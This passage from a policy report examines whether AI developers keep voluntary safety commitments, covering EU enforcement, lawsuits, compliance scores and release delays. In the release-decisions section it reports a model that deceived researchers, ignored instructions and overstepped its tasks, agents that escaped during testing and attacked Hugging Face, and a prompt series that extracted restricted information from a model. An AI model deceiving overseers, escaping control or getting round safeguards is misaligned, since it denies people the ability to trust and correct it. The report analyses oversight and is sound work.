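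On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

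The code and the Act together therefore come closest of these instruments to passing the four-part test. They cover frontier models, set a condition for release, let an outsider challenge the developer's judgement and carry a serious penalty. Their main weakness is the condition, because the Commission may find it hard to prove that a risk was unacceptable when the company defined "acceptable". A developer also does not need the Commission's approval to launch, so any dispute will probably begin after the model is on sale.

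Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU investigations of large technology companies usually take more than a year, so four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers.

### Contracts, investors and the courts

A government can also write a standard into its contracts for buying AI. A supplier may refuse the contract, but if it accepts and breaks the terms, the government can cancel or sue. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The Justice Department has used this law against contractors that overstated their cybersecurity. California set up a certification system for AI vendors in 2026. It applies only to companies selling to the state, but the law firm Ropes & Gray thinks such standards can influence what other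 buyers demand.

The law firm also warns that voluntary frameworks can become standards of care. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable precautions, and usual industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. If most leading developers hire outside auditors under the White House accord, a developer that did not would have to justify that choice after an accident. However, following industry practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about two tugboats caught in a storm without working radios, a US appeals court held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

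A company can also be liable for what it tells investors when it sells shares. If its prospectus contains a false statement about something important, investors who lose money can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A developer could therefore be liable if its prospectus falsely said that it followed its safety policy. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Such warnings help protect the company, because it is hard to sue over a risk that the prospectus described. These lawsuits also compensate only investors, not other people harmed when a developer breaks its safety commitments.

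Private groups have also sued. A class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law against unauthorised access to computers, a claim that does not depend on a broken promise. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

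These warnings show that the companies knew about the danger, but they also make it harder to argue that the companies hid it. The nonprofits face another obstacle because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must normally have lost money or property. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an entire field of research under a law written for dishonest businesses. The nonprofits are seeking far more than California is in its suit, and their suit seems much less likely to succeed.

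### What Congress could do

Congress could settle most of these questions by passing a law on frontier models. But in September 2026, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews of these models mandatory. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of that month, Duball reported.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is about as long as Anthropic's latest release cycle.

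If a government had the power to block training, an outsider would judge the risk and the company could not ignore the result. Voluntary promises almost always fail these two parts of the four-part test. The power would also apply before release, when a dangerous model may already be able to escape or attack other systems. The hardest part would be defining which training is too risky. Anthropic has struggled to do this for its own models, and a government would have to defend its definition in court.

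Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could benefit from the plan. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily absorb the expense, while a start-up with $50 million might have to close.

Congress could deal with much of this problem by exempting small developers, as California did when it limited its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Stopping the largest companies from shaping the tests would be harder, because they employ many of the people who know how to write them. But Amodei's self-interest does not make the proposal wrong. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and a law that applied to every developer would remove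 that excuse.

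## Have the companies kept their promises?

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have only partly kept their promises. Researchers reviewed what the 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments had published by the end of 2024, and could confirm just over half of what they looked for. Of the 20 companies that promised at Seoul to publish a frontier safety framework, 12 had done so by December 2025. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies' own documents, so it is less reliable as a guide to what they do than to what they disclose.

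### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally and whether it reports their limitations. They collected documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

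The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3% (the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%). OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined that September averaged 44.6%.

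| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The paper gives two averages for this promise, which differ only in how they count Palantir. The researchers did not think Palantir developed frontier models, so they gave it full marks by default in their detailed scores. The lower average counts Palantir as zero and is the better guide, because Palantir's full marks do not reflect any company's security.

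Default marks also explain much of the high score for watermarking. Eight companies got all four points because their flagship models did not produce sound or images. With Palantir's three, that makes 35 points that nobody had to earn. Without them, the average falls to

(256 − 35) ÷ (480 − 35) = 221 ÷ 445 ≈ 50%.

The score for rewards is too low for a different reason. Companies promised either to set up a bounty programme for AI or to add AI to an existing one, but the rubric gives a point for each, so a company could keep its promise and score only 50%. If either is enough, 8 of the 16 companies kept this promise.

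Red-teaming is the promise most closely tied to the decision to release a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the subjects on the White House list. They were also the only two companies credited with sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Anthropic's score on access to its weights shows how the researchers awarded a single point:

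1. **The promise.** Companies would limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it".
2. **The criterion.** The company must show that it restricts access to the weights in particular. Limits on access to data or code do not count.
3. **The evidence.** In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to weights.
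4. **The score.** Anthropic got 0.

OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic's weights are its most valuable asset, so it probably also restricted which employees could copy them but had not published the statement the researchers were looking for.

The study also has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did because of it.

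### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The main Seoul promise is much easier to check. Each company was supposed to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone can see whether it did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that METR had online the month after the deadline, gives this picture of the 20 signatories:

| Status in March 2025 | Companies |
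|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft only | xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the company published a fuller version in August, six months late. The others hardly moved. In December 2025, METR still counted the same twelve companies, including xAI. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had published no framework by June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

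To keep the promise, a company must publish a framework that contains thresholds and conditions for halting. In METR's comparison from December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies, 30% of the signatories, had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

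The Midas Project (2025) had been similarly critical soon after the deadline, reporting that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. This standard is demanding, since it groups Meta, which had published a framework, with Mistral, which had not.

### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

A company that has published a framework can still ignore it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on The Midas Project's tracking, describes several disputed cases from 2025 and 2026.

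**xAI.** xAI's August 2025 framework set limits on answering restricted requests and on dishonesty. Under the dishonesty limit, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This defence is weak because the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, and a coding model that works by itself may pose more of that risk than a chatbot does. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

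**Google.** In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first pointed to its existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had done more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but Google had not confirmed it.

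**OpenAI.** In the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the required safeguards, OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read it and disagreed. OpenAI had acknowledged deep in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

xAI's case is the clearest because the company had committed to a number, which leaves less to argue about. The other two depend on phrases that the companies wrote and then interpreted for themselves. Companies also have an incentive to interpret test results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements as a result.

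Frequent revisions make such checks harder. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic went through five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so anyone judging a decision from that period must first work out which version applied.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest assessment of 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The indicators cover much more than promises, including military work, whistleblower protection and results on safety benchmarks. The previous grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

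| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

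Small changes in the grades mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions, and reviewers can weight the indicators however they like. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. xAI did not return the survey this time, which may have contributed to its lower grade, though the reviewers also found serious gaps in its testing.

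The survey did produce some information that companies had little reason to advertise. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to any outside body. Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their frameworks under the Seoul commitments into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on theirs. The institute could not verify these answers.

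### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as a preview on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published the card, and that critics saw this as breaking the promises it had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

Google published a short model card in April, almost a month after the release. The card did not mention external testing until 28 April, when Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part but did not name them. Google also would not tell journalists whether any government had tested the model.

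The British government, which had helped to obtain the Seoul commitments, responded in a written answer on 7 July, published in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The minister Feryal Clark said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all the major developers.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). They asked the company to set a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a dangerous race if companies treated such commitments as optional.

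Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It told Fortune (2025) that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But Google also told TIME that it had given U.K. AISI the model only after the March release. The statement to Fortune was accurate that the institute had tested the model, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking the testing happened before release.

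Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The White House commitment to publish reports has no deadline, so a late report did not clearly break it. The Seoul text calls for risk assessments before deployment, with outside evaluators "as appropriate", and Google could say it had done its own tests before release. PauseAI itself accused Google only of violating the spirit of that commitment.

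The accusation about disclosure is much stronger. At Seoul, companies agreed to disclose how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in their testing. Google declined to do so for five months. The text allows exceptions for risk and commercial sensitivity, but these seem unlikely to cover the name of a government institute. Google probably broke this promise, at least until August. Nobody had the authority to rule on it, and Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

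### What the scores measure

Google's case was easy to investigate because Google had promised to publish something. Most promises are about conduct, and the scores for those can be much too high or much too low.

Salesforce publicly reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it no points for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It also got no points for two external exercises because it gave too little detail about them. Nvidia got the point for external red-teaming because it had taken part in a public red-teaming event. Salesforce scored 0% for red-teaming and Nvidia scored 67%, although on this evidence Salesforce may well have done more testing.

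A company can also score well on a promise while doing something that undermines it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. The researchers noted that Meta also uses end-to-end encryption, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms, but they gave credit for any constructive step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep a promise without publishing any evidence of it. Only the promise on public reports required publication, and keeping security details secret can be sensible. The Future of Life Institute also relies on what companies disclose. It left out their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

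A low score is still worth taking seriously. Companies made these promises partly to earn public trust, and promises that nobody can check do little to earn it. A company can also usually describe its security programme in general terms without helping a thief, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

The promise on public reports is itself a promise to disclose information. The companies' average score of 64% means that the researchers found less than two-thirds of the information they expected. This somewhat overstates the breaches, because the researchers scored each company on its flagship model whether or not the promise covered it. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model that probably fell outside the July scope clause, so Microsoft lost two points for information it may never have promised to publish.

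### Evidence from the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer, and researchers can measure the outcomes in some of them. The standard example is Responsible Care, which the main US association of chemical manufacturers set up in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

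According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association required all of its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, to join the programme. They agreed to ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set their own targets. A company that promised to keep reducing waste could redesign a factory or use less paper in the office. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the results. No outsider had to check the results. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

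Such a programme could plausibly work without penalties, because lagging companies would be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers would adopt new values, and members would learn from one another. It could also attract companies that wanted a better reputation without the effort. Heavy polluters would have the most to gain from joining, and any member could do little while the others improved the industry's reputation. Membership would then be a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike.

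The results favoured the second prediction. Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the researchers had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and controlled for plant size and product type. Members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Members did not necessarily become dirtier, and they may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not control for. But a large benefit from the programme should have shown up in this comparison. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

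The programme later became stricter. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, described its mandatory compliance and auditing as remarkable, since similar measures in other industries still appeared to be voluntary. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report that credited this research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King also lists what the more effective programmes have in common:

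- pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation;
- clear and impartial checks, often by third parties;
- a forum where members can negotiate new rules.

These observations about which programmes succeed do not show how much of the improvement comes from audits. Strong outside pressure might lead a company both to accept auditors and to clean up its factories.

### How far does the comparison hold?

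AI commitments resemble early Responsible Care in design. Companies set their own thresholds, mostly judge their own compliance and face no penalty from the other signatories. The motives are similar too. Nash compared codes across US industries and found that trade associations impose them where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself.

Some of the differences favour AI. A company can hide more easily among 180 chemical manufacturers than among six signatories of the White House accord, which journalists and rivals watch closely. Theories of collective action also predict that small groups cooperate more easily, because a large member may gain enough from the industry's good name to bear more than its share of the cost. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example. Leading AI developers might reason the same way, since a disaster at one could bring strict regulation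 for all.

A chemical company that pays to clean up its factory does not normally lose its whole market to a competitor that hasn't done so, but an AI developer that delays a model for several months might. The most serious harms from AI may also be rare and sudden, so years without a catastrophe would not show that a company had been careful.

Nobody can repeat the chemical study for AI. That study compared pollution from members and non-members, but there is no equivalent measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. Nearly all the leading American developers have also signed at least one commitment, which leaves few others to compare them with. The chemical evidence is a good reason to doubt that promises without checks or penalties will work, but it cannot show how well AI companies are keeping theirs.

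The US nuclear industry may offer a more useful model. Its association inspects power plants itself, and by the time of King and Lenox's study it had twice passed its findings to the federal regulator. The regulator then carried out its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. The September 2026 accord, by contrast, does not require anyone to tell a regulator what a developer's outside auditor finds.

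## Has a commitment ever delayed, narrowed or stopped a release?

Developers have delayed, narrowed and cancelled releases for safety reasons, mostly in 2026. No company in the cases below said that a promise to a government required it to hold back a model. The companies usually cited their own judgement of the risk, and sometimes a published policy. The clearest outside influence came from the US government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit another model.

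The last column of this table is a judgement about whether the same thing would have happened without the policy or agency cited.

| Release | What changed | Who decided | Policy or agency cited | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic added stricter safeguards | Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Policy | Some safeguards, but probably weaker ones |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Only selected partners got access | Anthropic | Its own view of the model's hacking ability | Yes, since no rule seems to have required it |
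| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both three days after launching Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export controls | No |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About 20 customers got it first | OpenAI, at the administration's request | The executive order of 2 June | Not so narrowly |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI added stronger cyber safeguards | OpenAI | Its Preparedness Framework | Some of them |
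| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI | Its safety standards | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | The public waited 13 days longer than specialists | Google | The government's voluntary process and Google's own phased approach | Unclear |
| Unnamed Anthropic models, autumn 2026 | Launches slipped | Anthropic | Its standard for misuse classifiers | Unclear |

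A delayed or limited release is by itself weak evidence that commitments work, because developers held models back before any government asked them to. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November.

### Models their developers held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release. It was the company's first card for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had found the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says the aim was to let defenders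 get ahead before less careful groups had similar models.

Anthropic always meant this to be temporary. WaveSpeed, an AI company, quotes Anthropic as saying its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of this class safely at scale. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, on 9 June, so the public waited 63 days.

Anthropic's published policy probably did not require the delay, since its July 2026 version has no threshold for hacking. Government pressure is also an unlikely cause, because President Trump signed the executive order on testing eight weeks later. David Sacks, who advises Trump, described Anthropic as influencing the government instead. In O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Sacks recalls Amodei coming to Washington in April with a warning that "got everyone really worried". Commercial reasons are harder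 to rule out. Selling a tool that criminals then used could have brought lawsuits, and a company short of computing power may prefer fewer customers.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling a launch planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

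This is the best example of a developer cancelling a model over its own test results, but the decision is hard to trace to a published promise. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has no threshold for lying to researchers, so the "bar" may come from a later or unpublished standard.

The timing also allows for other causes. OpenAI had paused training eight days earlier because a research model had reached the internet, and its president signed the White House accord the next day. A model that disobeyed instructions could also have embarrassed the company in front of customers. OpenAI was in a position to cancel it because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

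### Anthropic's delays in autumn 2026

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed several delays at Anthropic, and news reports partly confused them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release. But the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights.

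Anthropic had separately paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei did not name the models or say how long either delay lasted, which makes both delays hard to check.

Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company in a close race. If Anthropic were three months (13 weeks) ahead of its nearest rival, it would give up

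6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46%

of its lead, assuming that the rival did not slow down too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had simply decided that it needed a higher standard than it then met. That suggests a new decision by its leaders, not a threshold in an existing policy.

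A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. A training schedule from before November would show whether the pause was real, and the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to see one.

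### Safeguards added at a threshold

Company policies most plausibly changed a decision when a model reached a threshold and its developer added safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 protections its policy required. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level for biology. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later went through much the same process.

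In these cases, the developer had named the danger before the tests and said what it would do. It would probably have added some protection without a policy, since no company wants its product involved in an attack. But strict safeguards also annoy customers, so a company that thought only about sales might have chosen weaker ones. Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

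The Seoul commitments deserve less credit, because Anthropic had published its policy eight months earlier and OpenAI's policy also predated them. The commitments may have made the policies harder to abandon. All of these models still went on sale.

### Releases the government limited

The Fable 5 case shows how quickly a government can reverse a release. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic red-team the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal "jailbreak", a method that broadly defeats the safeguards.

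At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

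Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information from Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to officials, including the Treasury Secretary, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and found no risk beyond those posed by other available models, O'Brien reported.

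The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, Enterprise AI World reported in *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Here a binding order led to voluntary promises, the reverse of what supporters of commitments usually hope for.

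OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a more mixed case. On 26 June, the company limited the model to about 20 customers. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, so its policy did not require this limit. The company cited the executive order, although officials did not finish the testing framework until August.

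OpenAI said it disliked the process and did not want it to become permanent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026). But it also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that the model might create unforeseen risks when people combined it with other tools. OpenAI might therefore have staged the release anyway, but Altman had planned an open launch, so the government was almost certainly responsible for the limit to approved customers. News of official approval for a wider release came 12 days later.

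### Releases that went ahead despite doubts

An older case is GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Outside testers had been able to try earlier snapshots for months, so the rush affected the last and most relevant tests. OpenAI had already promised the White House that it would red-team its models, but the promise set no minimum testing time, so a week was enough to keep it.

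In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that, without the right safeguards, the model could help people make biological weapons, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Competitors were hurrying out their own models at the time. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February without the ASL-3 protections, and said in the system card that its next model might well need them. This is good evidence that Anthropic was under pressure to release, but not that its leaders overruled their staff, because further tests may have answered the team's concerns.

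The GPT-6 Astra release of September 2026 belongs here too, despite its extra safeguards, because OpenAI released the model before the UK AI Security Institute had finished testing it as an agent. No known commitment required OpenAI to wait.

### How could outsiders tell the causes apart?

An outsider trying to show that a company's own policy caused a decision would want a version of the policy published before the tests, a threshold for the relevant risk, and a system card reporting a result that reached that threshold. The evidence for Opus 4 meets this standard fairly well, but the evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra does not. Internal records of who recommended what, and when, would be stronger evidence. A policy revised shortly before a launch is weaker evidence, because the company may have written the rule to fit the decision.

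Government pressure usually leaves evidence in letters, officials' accounts and the timing of events. In the case of Fable 5, an official confirmed a dated order, and the models returned as soon as the department withdrew it. Google's staged release of Argon is harder to interpret because only Google has described the government's part in it.

Companies rarely publish the launch calendars, computing cost estimates and legal advice that would contain evidence of commercial or legal caution. The Federal Trade Commission's demands for documents and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal some of this evidence. Outsiders can also watch whether a launch date moves when a rival releases a model.

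These causes can also work together. A company might write a strict policy because it fears lawsuits, or follow one more carefully because officials are watching. The record of where policies worked and where they failed is also incomplete. Engineers may drop a dangerous feature because of a policy before anyone proposes a release, so outsiders never see the policy's effect. Staff who lose an argument about a risky launch may keep quiet about it.

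### What promises about release do not reach

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but withholding a model does not stop the developer's staff from using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during testing, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues more broadly that once an AI is capable of taking control, intervening at its public release will probably be too late, because the developer may already have used it to build a more dangerous successor.

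The essay adds that long delays to public release could do harm by widening the gap between what companies have and what everyone else understands. This is a good reason to regulate internal use as well, though it hardly justifies selling a model with poor safeguards. The Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the September 2026 accord cover parts of development, but the 2023 promises on testing and reporting do not. Anthropic's recent limit on staff use shows that a developer can restrict a model at this stage. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

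**Open weights.** Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because the weights were on computers it controlled. No order could disable a model that thousands of people had downloaded. OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution in July 2025, when it delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. It released the model that August.

Withholding a closed model also gives defenders only limited time. Downloadable Chinese models have recently trailed closed ones by about half a year, so defenders who get early access may have only a few months to repair their systems.

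A promise binds only the companies that make it, and new companies can appear after a summit. For example, Reflection AI, an American start-up founded in 2024, did not sign the Seoul commitments. The US government can still exercise authority over an American company that never signed, but only by using a law, as it did with Anthropic.

The Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not. No Chinese company signed the White House accord. Chinese developers face binding rules at home, including security assessments before many public releases, but these rules focus on content that the government considers harmful and may not address the risks that American frameworks do. Stamos objected that withdrawing Fable 5 held back an American company while Chinese models with similar abilities remained available.

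### Does competition undo restraint?

A small table can show the usual argument that it does. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model whose safeguards need six more weeks of work. Each can wait or release now. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A releases** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

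If B waits, A gets 7 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both release and get 3, although each would get 6 if both waited. Promising each other to wait doesn't change these payoffs, so each still has a reason to break the promise.

One reply is that early release has costs this table leaves out. Customers may leave, good researchers may work elsewhere, and victims may sue. If these costs come to 2 points, the table changes:

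| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

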